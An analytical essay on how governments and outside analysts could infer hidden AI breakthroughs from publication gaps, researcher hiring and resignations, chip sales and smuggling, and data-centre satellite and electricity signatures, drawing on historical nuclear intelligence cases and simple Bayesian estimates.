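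Continued publication doesn't rule out a breakthrough either. DeepSeek advanced while publishing its methods, and a company hiding a breakthrough could release minor papers on the same subject to keep its publication count from dropping. This would take little effort, since most companies have unremarkable results to spare.

### Voluntary evidence on automated research

AI developers publish especially little about AI that speeds up AI research. Toner and colleagues found that evidence on it is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies have little incentive to spend money collecting the figures, and publishing them can reveal research methods to competitors. The figures they do release need careful reading, because a company raising money has reason to publish signs of rapid automation and leave out signs of a plateau.

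The workshop proposed indicators that could make the evidence more regular. Toner and colleagues marked three of them as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now:

- the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the same task takes a person
- the pace of improvement in training methods, for example through changes in effective compute
- the impressions of researchers inside the companies

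Outsiders can measure the first on any model they can use, but not on models a company keeps private. Measuring the second and third mostly depends on the companies. Another suggestion was to track how much work staff delegate to AI, including the share of improvements for which an AI system would deserve to be first author. Outsiders have almost no way to estimate that.

The report also ranks tests of research ability by level, from software engineering and running experiments, to proposing ideas, to directing a research programme. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and warned that little evidence of progress there might appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggest measuring how quickly AI advances through the lower levels. This could give an outside analyst some idea of when to expect a hidden gain, but not which company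 has one.

Regular reporting would also help an outside analyst interpret silence. If a company published its effective compute every quarter and then stopped, the break would be much easier to interpret than a missing research paper, because the analyst would know exactly which figure should have appeared and when. However, Toner and colleagues caution that strict legal requirements could give company lawyers more control over what staff now share with officials informally. A home government might then get better statistics but less candid information from staff.

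### Attempts to detect nuclear work from papers

Scher points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, collects and analyses open publications as part of that work, and suggests that the same practice would work well for public AI research. However, the IAEA can follow up on a suspicious paper with questions and a visit, which an AI analyst cannot do.

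Researchers have also tried to automate the reading of publication records. In *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*, Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024) asked whether papers could reveal that a person, organisation or country intended to develop a nuclear technology before it did so. They used inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a series of choices and infers the goal that best explains them. Here the choices were the subjects of authors' successive papers, and the team used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible goal. They applied the method to 29,196 records from Scopus, a database of scientific papers.

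The paper tests its method on a civil nuclear capability and describes the result as a proof of concept, so it provides no error rate for secret weapons research. It expects errors because observers see only part of what researchers do, the data are sparse and unlabelled, and simultaneous activities can produce confusing signals. It proposes using the method to decide which activities deserve further investigation, a more modest use than raising an alarm.

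*Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (2023) uses a much larger collection, 531,000 papers from 2015 to 2021, to forecast how expertise develops in fields relevant to nuclear proliferation. Its search terms include "centrifuge", "enriched uranium" and "plutonium". Researchers can check such a forecast against later publications, but even a very accurate one would not show how often the method finds concealed research.

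Neither study measures the rate of false alarms when looking for secret programmes, which is the number an analyst most needs. That rate would be hard to obtain for any method, because few secret weapons programmes have been confirmed, and a country that looked suspicious but had no programme may never have had any reason to prove it. Both studies are also based on papers that exist, whereas Flerov drew his conclusion from the absence of papers. A forecast of expected publications could help by giving the analyst a baseline for the actual record, but someone would still have to test whether the shortfalls meant anything.

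### When silence on a narrow subject could still count

Even a company with a general policy of secrecy applies it fairly regularly, so a subject that departs from the pattern may be informative. Suppose a laboratory has a six-month embargo, and after it expires, papers resume on every strategic subject except one. If that subject used to average two papers a month, the probability of another six months without a paper by chance is e⁻¹², or about 6 in a million, so neither chance nor the embargo is a serious explanation for the gap.

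The analyst would then check whether the authors are still publishing on neighbouring subjects, which would have been revealing for the physicists whose silence Flerov noticed. The analyst would also check whether universities and rival companies are still publishing on the original subject. If they have stopped too, the idea may simply have failed. If they are still reporting good results, it is harder to believe that the company lost interest.

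Even evidence that a company withheld research would show only that the company thought the subject valuable. Managers must decide whether to withhold a paper before they know how well the method will work at scale, and many promising methods fail. When a withheld method fails, the company's silence is a false alarm for the analyst, and outsiders rarely learn of the failure.

To find out how informative gaps in publication are, researchers would need past cases with known outcomes. They would fix a list of subjects in advance, record when papers on each one stopped, and use later disclosures to date the companies' internal advances. People who had not seen the publication record should decide what counts as an advance. Researchers would then compare these subjects with others on which the same companies made no advance, including those where they tried and failed. The best source would be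 the companies' own records of papers they delayed or refused to approve, which a home government could request but a foreign government would have to steal.

A small collection of known advances would give only a rough estimate of how strongly silence indicates a breakthrough. If silence had preceded 6 of 10 known advances and had also occurred in 30% of a very large comparison group, the estimated likelihood ratio would be 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. But with only 10 advances, the 95% confidence interval for that 60% rate runs from about 26% to 88%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.9. Silence would be no evidence of an advance at the lower end, while at the upper end it would raise a 10% probability of an advance to about 24%.

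## Tracking where researchers go

Rudolf Peierls, whose 1940 memorandum with Otto Frisch had set out the case for a British bomb, spent part of the war trying to find out whether Germany was building one. In an American Institute of Physics oral history, he recalled that intelligence officers had asked him, through an intermediary, how they might find out. He suggested checking whether the people who would probably be involved had left their universities or were receiving a lot of visitors. He sent a list of names, beginning with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known physicist. The officers thought this peculiar, because Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record that he had ever left Britain.

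Peierls was horrified, and decided to do his own intelligence work from publications. Each semester the German journal *Physikalische Zeitschrift* listed the physics lectures at every German university. He trusted the lists because a false entry would have attracted attention locally. Nearly all the German physicists were in their usual places, lecturing on their usual subjects. A British or American list would have looked very different, partly because of atomic research.

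Heisenberg was an exception. He was a professor in Leipzig but was not lecturing, and a student there thanked a different physicist for help with a paper that should have interested Heisenberg. He did give a formal lecture in Vienna, but it contained nothing new. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg was "up to something". Peierls found more names in a journal of abstracts by noting who summarized papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation, the process that enriches uranium. Although he didn't find everyone, his main impression was of "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

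### What normal lecture lists could rule out

Peierls was right about the scale of the German project, but the lists were weaker evidence than they seem. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, explains that in 1939 the German army chose to spread fission research among institutes in Hamburg, Leipzig, Heidelberg and elsewhere instead of concentrating it in Berlin. So a physicist could work on uranium and still give his usual lectures. About one hundred scientists became involved, according to The New York Review of Books.

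By the end of 1941 the German physicists had shown that a reactor was feasible, at almost the same time as the British and Americans. A 150-page report then urged the army to expand the work to an industrial scale. The army refused because the war was going badly and critical materials were scarce, and it never reconsidered. If it had agreed, many physicists would probably have had to leave their universities, and Peierls might have seen the lists change.

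Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose the chance of finding nearly everyone at his post is 80% if there is no uranium project, 70% if there is a small one spread across universities, and 10% if there is a crash programme. Comparing each kind of project with no project,

likelihood ratio for a crash programme = 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125

likelihood ratio for a small project = 0.7 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.9.

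Signs of normal activity can be strong evidence against a secret project, but only if the project would have disrupted that activity. An analyst who starts with even odds between a crash programme and no project ends with odds of 1 to 8, or an 11% probability of a crash programme. If the alternatives are instead a small project and no project, the probability of a project falls only from 50% to 47%.

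### Why the fear of a German bomb lasted

In 1942 American scientists thought Germany was between six months and two years ahead in developing an atomic bomb. Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence gives their reasons: Germany had excellent physicists, strong industry, a head start and a government that would surely want such a weapon. These were good reasons to expect a bomb project, but they were not direct evidence of one. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, recalled that without "positive knowledge to the contrary" he had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb.

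There was also worrying physical evidence. The German army had taken about 1,200 tons of uranium ore from Belgium in 1940. According to HistoryNet, Germany had also rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material for slowing neutrons in a reactor, soon after an Allied attack damaged it. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, partly because Heisenberg's movements were so easy to account for. Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but he would not treat the question as settled until someone could explain the ore and the early interest of German scientists, which lecture lists could not do.

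Groves had already set up the Alsos mission to check. Its scientists and intelligence officers followed the Allied armies into Italy, France and Germany. The Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014) describes how the mission's London office compiled dossiers on where the leading German scientists lived and worked, which the teams later used to find them. In November 1944 the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found a large collection of papers at the university in Strasbourg. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves was still not entirely convinced. In 1945 his staff found about 1,100 tons of the ore near Stassfurt, and he reported that this seemed to remove any possibility of a German bomb in that war.

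Goudsmit's later account was less reliable on the physics. He claimed the Germans had imagined a bomb as a runaway reactor, which Walker shows to be wrong. He also exaggerated Heisenberg's importance, as Heisenberg himself did. Paul Harteck in Hamburg was perhaps the project's most effective scientist, and Kurt Diebner was the army's expert on nuclear physics. Anyone who judged the German effort mainly by Heisenberg's movements would have missed much of it.

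The Americans then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. Many of them regarded Soviet science as backward, and Groves thought Soviet industry would need at least 20 years to produce a bomb. Houghton notes that Groves based this partly on the failure of Germany, a stronger industrial power, to build one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Applying the method to AI

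An analyst of AI would start by listing the skills each kind of breakthrough needs, to avoid choosing people for their fame. A much larger training run needs engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together. A better algorithm may need only the few people who have worked on the problem it solves. Automating AI research needs people who build coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) and the environments used to train them. The analyst would then record the employer, team, co-authors and conference appearances of each person with these skills, with dates.

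Peierls trusted lecture lists because they were for students, who would have noticed a mistake. This is also a good test of modern sources. A university timetable is similarly useful for tracking a professor who also works at an AI company. American employers who sponsor skilled foreign workers for H-1B visas must file details of the job, and the Department of Labor publishes the employer, job title, pay and place of work, though not the worker's name. A profile on a networking site is much weaker evidence, because its owner can leave it out of date for years.

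The table sets out what each sign could reveal and the most likely innocent cause.

| Sign | Larger training run | Better algorithm | AI that speeds up AI research | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of employer | Engineers from very large computing clusters join | Several specialists in one method join the same company | Builders of coding agents join | Higher pay |
| Co-authorship | Little | Researchers from separate groups begin working together, then stop publishing | Little | The project ended |
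| Conference attendance | Little | Specialists stop attending sessions on their subject | Little | Travel budgets, visas or travel restrictions |
| Job advertisements | Openings in power, cooling and networking | Little, as the company would not describe the method | Fewer openings for junior research engineers | Expansion or a hiring freeze |
| Team transfers | Staff move from customer services to training | People from unrelated subjects join one small team | Staff move to internal research tools | Reorganisation |
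| Resignations | Little | Researchers leave to exploit an idea themselves | Staff object to the pace or the safeguards | Money, exhaustion or personal disputes |

Job advertisements are probably the most useful of these for detecting a larger training run, since a company can't easily hire hundreds of technicians in secret. They are much less useful for detecting a new algorithm, because the company may already employ everyone it needs, and a transfer between two teams in the same building may leave no public record.

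Tracking people is most promising when a government suspects a secret state project but doesn't know where it is. If twenty specialists left different employers within a few months and none of them appeared anywhere else, their disappearance would be hard to explain as ordinary career moves. A German reader of American lecture lists could have looked for this pattern in 1943. A careful government could still hide such a group inside a public project that plausibly needed the same skills.

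Ordinary turnover produces many false alarms. A team of 20 people with 20% annual turnover loses one person a quarter on average. If members decide independently whether to leave, the chance that three or more leave in a given quarter is about 8%. An analyst watching 50 such teams would see about four of these clusters a quarter, even if nothing unusual were happening. Clusters are more common than this in practice, because researchers who start a company often take colleagues with them.

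### Three hiring episodes

Meta's recruitment in 2025 was highly visible. In June the company agreed to invest more than $14 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. At the end of the month Mark Zuckerberg told staff that Wang would lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named eleven recruits, most of them from OpenAI. Several had worked on reasoning models, which take many intermediate steps before answering.

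An outsider could fairly have inferred from the hiring that Meta wanted to build better reasoning models and did not think its existing staff could do it quickly. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and many developers had found Meta's Llama 4 models disappointing in April 2025. The hiring was better evidence that Meta was behind than that it had made a secret advance. It was also weak evidence about whether OpenAI had made one. People might be reluctant to leave a company with a secret lead, but Meta's offers were large enough to tempt them anyway. The moves suggested that any secret methods at OpenAI might not stay exclusive for long.

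In July 2025 Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding tool, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. OpenAI had earlier tried to buy the company. Both frontier developers evidently valued coding agents highly, and these agents are central to automating AI research. But coding agents were also one of the easiest AI products to sell, which would explain the price even if neither developer had made an internal breakthrough.

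The third case involved very few people. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two of the founders of Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI. OpenAI may have shown them a remarkable secret result, but they might equally have wanted more compute or disagreed with their colleagues. An outsider could not tell from the move alone which explanation was right, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

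### What a resignation can reveal

Public resignations attract more attention than hiring, partly because the people who resign often explain themselves. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises. The same week Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that she had resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. Both raised serious concerns, but neither reported a secret advance, so an analyst would be wrong to count either resignation as a warning of one.

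A resignation can also reflect important information that outsiders cannot infer from it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, at the end of 1944. He later explained that his purpose there had ended once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, but the official reason at the time was concern for his wife in Poland. A German agent who learned of his departure would have had no reason to connect it with what the Allies knew about Germany.

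Confidentiality agreements have a similar effect on AI researchers. Someone who has seen an alarming result may be free to say that a company is moving too fast but not to describe the result. The analyst should ask what the person could have seen. A resignation deserves more weight if the person worked directly on the relevant system, describes a particular event and gives up a lot of money by leaving. Several resignations from one team may add little if the same argument with a manager caused them all.

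### What verification researchers propose

Researchers who study how to enforce AI treaties have considered monitoring people as well as chips, though they emphasise persuading people to talk more than tracking their jobs. Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms and notes that financial intelligence might detect hiring. He suggests that agencies search for unknown projects by first identifying the people and organisations likely to take part, as they have done to find secret weapons programmes. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective methods against covert projects.

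He also suggests paying whistleblowers. His model is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for a whistleblower's family could be another incentive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, also considers payment but warns that other countries may see it as bribing their citizens to defect.

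Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and can be used to test claims about models, development practices and chip production. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that an employee might accidentally reveal a violation in an interview. But a government can hold formal interviews only if the other side allows them, so they are not outside indicators. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence work, by contrast, may succeed without cooperation, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. States with weak intelligence services could rely on states with stronger ones, but would have to trust what those states chose to share.

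Tracking researchers becomes less useful as AI takes over research. Scher argues that most AI research currently needs both human experts and compute, but that with sufficiently capable AI it would need only compute. A developer could then greatly expand its research without hiring anyone. Copies of an AI system don't change employers or attend conferences, and they are much harder to detect than people. Personnel records would therefore be least useful for detecting hidden gains from automated research.

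### Limits on watching individuals

A government that tracks researchers also keeps files on people who have done nothing wrong. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to record how people exercise their right to free speech, which includes publishing papers and speaking at conferences. The act has exceptions for law enforcement and for records that another statute authorises. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it doesn't cover the many AI researchers in the United States who are neither.

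The China Initiative shows the danger of officials treating career details as suspicious. The US Justice Department began the programme in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, and its prosecutors charged academics over undisclosed links with China. They later dropped several of the cases, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the programme in 2022 after critics accused it of racial profiling. False alarms about people can do more harm than the wasted analyst time caused by false alarms about data centres, because they can end careers.

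Scher warns that governments could misuse such monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He regards whistleblower channels as much less invasive. An agency could reduce the risk by counting moves between teams and employers without storing names, and by requiring a warrant before anyone examined an individual. It would lose some information, since the one specialist whose departure matters would be counted the same as anyone else. Heavy surveillance might also lose information, because researchers who knew a government was watching them would have good reason to stop updating their profiles and to say less in public.

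## Following chip purchases, data centres and electricity

Copies of an AI system run on chips that somebody has to buy, even though they don't change employers as human researchers do. Western analysts learned a good deal about early nuclear programmes from what those programmes bought, and two of these cases show how much purchases can reveal.

### Calcium and lithium

In December 1946 a chemical engineer in Berlin volunteered that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. He believed that atomic work used calcium as a "slowing agent". *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt's first-hand account, explains that his section of American atomic intelligence knew that German chemists had instead used calcium during the war to turn uranium oxide into uranium metal, the fuel for a reactor.

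The section then asked how much calcium ordinary industry used. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons of the metal a month for radio tubes, and American firms made 3 to 5 tons a year for non-atomic purposes. The Soviet Union wanted 30 tons a month, at least 70 times the American figure. It also wanted the calcium distilled, with less than one part per million of boron or cadmium, which absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. An intelligence report in the National Security Archive concluded from the specifications that the calcium was for an atomic project "beyond any shadow of a doubt". By the end of 1947 the factory had made 337 tons of undistilled calcium and 112 tons of distilled. The purity limits ruled out ordinary uses for the calcium, whereas nobody managed to rule out ordinary uses for Iraq's aluminium tubes before the Iraq war.

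The analysts identified the purpose correctly but expected the first bomb test too late. In June 1947 they inferred that the Soviet Union was planning two plutonium reactors totalling 500 megawatts (MW). Their estimate of Soviet uranium ore was too low to supply reactors on that scale, and they gave that estimate more weight than the inference. By mid-1949 the stock of distilled calcium was enough for 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate allowed a probable 850. They put the earliest possible test in mid-1950 and thought mid-1953 more likely, but the Soviet Union tested in August 1949. Lowenhaupt blames his section's hubris in not considering that the Soviet planners might know how much uranium they could get.

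The best figures came from a British agent at Bitterfeld, who supplied monthly records of each box shipped. Western services had very few sources inside the Soviet programme, but its supplier was in occupied Germany, where engineers could cross to the West and sell what they knew.

In the second case, the economist Armen Alchian used public share prices to investigate what fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. He worked at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, but his colleagues would not tell him. He listed the candidates, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, looked up which companies produced them and followed their share prices. The price of one, the Lithium Corporation of America, soared. He circulated a memorandum, and RAND's head told him to withdraw it. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb fuelled with lithium.

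Alchian remembered the price rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, found that the shares ended 1953 at $5.125, slightly below where they had started the year. They reached $8.875 just before the test and passed $13 only on 23 March. Most of the rise therefore came after the months Alchian said he had studied.

The share price still rose by more than 20% in the last months of 1953, according to Struby (2024) in *Explosive returns*, and the rise was statistically significant from mid-November to mid-December. The result is fragile, because ending the comparison period in June instead of July makes it no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The rise could also be explained by the company's report on 30 November that revenue per share was eight times higher than a year earlier. Bomb work may have produced some of that revenue,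 but an investor who knew nothing about bombs would still have had reason to buy the shares.

Alchian had the advantage of a short list of possible answers, each linked to a small company. Newhard left DuPont, Monsanto and Westinghouse out of his test because they were too large and varied for one metal to affect their share prices. AI chip suppliers are more like DuPont. Nvidia sells to almost every developer, so one developer's secret order would be hard to detect from its share price.

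### From the factory to the owner

Chip production is the easiest stage to watch because so few companies are involved. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI treaties, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that goes beside them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

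Chip output is growing so fast that a large order means little by itself. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it supplies to Google, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. Across the industry, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. A developer that doubled its purchases over nine months would only be keeping pace with the industry.

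The next step is to match chips to buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's records, which cover 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these (78%) to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify.

The "chips" in the paper are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* equates 1 million H100-equivalents with about 5% of the world total, which fits a total of about 20 million. The unit is approximate. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, it is calculated by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by an H100's, so two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents may perform differently on a real training run.

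Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of that size would be very large, and the accounts may not be precise enough to support even that limit. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. This accounting error had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the world total, as much as the supposed limit.

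Finding the owner is also much easier than finding the chips. The facilities that Epoch AI had located held only about 3 million chips, 15% of the total. At least 12.7 million more had a known owner but no known address. Most of this gap exists because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and has continued to add them. But a government that knew how many chips a company owned would often not know which building they were in.

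The owner may not be the user either. AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that "the arrangement for any given data center is sometimes secret". The user can be uncertain even when the owner is known. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one such data centre, in Nebraska, holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and cost $9 billion. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative".

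### Chips that disappear on the way

A cluster built from smuggled chips would not appear in anyone's sales records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is equivalent to about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

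Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first was to add up the chips that prosecutors and journalists allege smugglers diverted from legitimate buyers. They total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90% of them. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company. In the other, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported tens of thousands more chips than its Malaysian data centres hold. Most of the allegations have not been proved in court.

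Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling never comes to light. It assumed a detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, drawing partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The choice matters enormously. If half of the 300,000 alleged chips reached China, then

total smuggled = 150,000 ÷ detection rate,

which is about 190,000 chips at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25% and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI's full calculation gives a similar range, from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

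The second approach started from the Chinese market, where selling restricted chips is legal, so sellers advertise and reporters can count them. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by an estimate of each one's annual sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then allowed for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first approach. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway.

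Other evidence points to smuggling on a similar scale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered the sellers' figures unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

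None of this amounts to a hidden cluster of 660,000 chips. One Chinese seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Smuggled chips spread across hundreds of buyers would be useful for ordinary business but not for a frontier training run. An analyst would be more interested in a few very large orders that ended up with the same buyer. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which US rules generally allow. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how China uses this computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

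A well-run state effort could do better than private smugglers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing power China could divert under a future agreement with the United States to slow AI development. The estimate assumes that the United States monitors chips competently and that China starts a competent diversion effort a year before the agreement takes effect. With 80% confidence, the group estimates that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

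The range would be about 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents if applied to the present world total of 20.2 million. The total would be much larger by the time of any agreement, and 1% of a total ten times the present one would be about 2 million. The estimate is a poor guide to diversion today, because there is no agreement and far less monitoring than it assumes. It also uses a high standard of proof, whereas an intelligence analyst can act on ambiguous evidence. A programme that left no unambiguous trace might still leave enough evidence to justify a closer look.

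### What satellites can find

The chips go into data centres, and the largest of these are hard to miss. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which will cover more land than 450 football pitches and use as much electricity as the population of Seattle. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features distinguish an AI data centre in satellite images: cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Building permits often give the address, and free low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put up the walls, which gives an observer months of notice.

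Cooling equipment is the most useful of the three because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* measures the chillers and cooling towers in a photograph to work out how much power the site can use.

Identifying data centres from images works much less well for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report tests of an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s. It missed all four below that size, which used 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

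The signature fades because smaller sites use more ordinary equipment.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Where else the equipment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

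A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but gives off as much heat as a far larger building. Cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard a row of towers beside a small building as an anomaly. That is reasonable, but 3% of several million buildings is still more than 100,000, so identification has to rely mainly on the size of the towers. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers, and its chillers would look normal on a hospital. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

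The 10 MW limit rests on a single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and more effort. Four failures are also very few, and even a classifier that found half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. A perfect record on large data centres also does not show how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for them, and therefore how many false leads an agency would have to follow.

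Deliberate concealment makes sites of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Concealment can also make an empty search much weaker evidence that no site exists. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability that a country has a secret site of a certain size, searches for it and finds nothing. If the search would have found 90% of such sites, the probability falls to about 1%. If concealment has reduced that detection rate to 50%, the probability falls only to about 5%. Analysts who report an empty search should therefore include an estimate of the share of sites it would have missed.

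Satellites are the natural choice for any unilateral monitoring of computing power. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures from better angles, but a country can close its airspace to them. Ground sensors can detect vibration from compressors and fans, even when the site is underground. They have to be close by, so they are useful for checking a suspected location but not for searching a country.

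### Reading electricity use

Electricity use is a second way to find a data centre, because a data centre draws almost as much power at night as during the day, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Using electricity data also has a precedent. According to a declassified CIA document, American analysts used data on the electric power available to Soviet isotope separation plants to estimate Soviet uranium production.

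Aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A steady load of 10 MW would be worth checking, but a hidden site drawing 0.1 MW would be one among millions of business customers.

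Power records and satellite images are most useful together. If satellites miss 30% of sites and power records miss 40%, and the misses are unrelated, only 12% of sites escape both. But the misses may be related. A state that built a data centre underground with its own generators would hide it from both methods. A home government can also obtain utility records far more easily than a foreign one can.

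Once analysts have found a site, they can use its power to estimate how many chips it holds. The cooling system and other equipment also need electricity, so Epoch AI divides a site's total power by about 1.3 to get the power that reaches the computers. The next step depends heavily on the kind of chip:

H100-equivalents = (site power ÷ 1.3) × H100-equivalents per MW.

The last term can change substantially. Google's Omaha site now has about 840 H100-equivalents for each megawatt that reaches its computers, and Epoch AI expects newer chips to raise this to about 2,300 by late 2028. A site with a total power of 100 MW would hold about 65,000 H100-equivalents at the first rate and 176,000 at the second. An operator could therefore nearly triple a site's computing power by replacing its chips, without drawing more electricity or adding cooling towers. An observer would have to learn about the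 new chips from sales records or from someone who had seen them arrive.

Denser chips also allow more computing power at sites below the limit for satellite detection. At the 2028 rate, a site with a total power of 10 MW would hold about 18,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

### New research on existing chips

Better algorithms, which need no new hardware, also shrink the site that a given capability requires. Suppose a capability now takes 100,000 H100-equivalents and about 100 MW. If methods improve threefold each year, in two years it would take about 11,000 H100-equivalents, and with chips 2.7 times as efficient the site would need about 4 MW. Clymer's classifier found no sites that small. The smaller site matters most for a state or company trying to catch up in secret, because the leading developers would probably use the better methods on their large clusters to reach greater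 capabilities.

They could also give research a larger share of the chips they already have. Data centres that serve customers can also run experiments, and the two uses look the same in satellite images. Network traffic reveals little more, because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the building. An agency that could measure both electricity and outside traffic might notice a site using as much power as before while sending less data to customers. But that drop could be hard to detect, because chatbots send mostly text, which takes up very little of a network's capacity.

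Customers might notice if a developer moved chips from serving them to research. For example, a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents might use 600,000 to serve customers and 400,000 for research. If it moved 100,000 from customers to research, it would have 25% more computing power for research and 17% less for customers. A cut that large could cause slower answers, tighter usage limits or higher prices.

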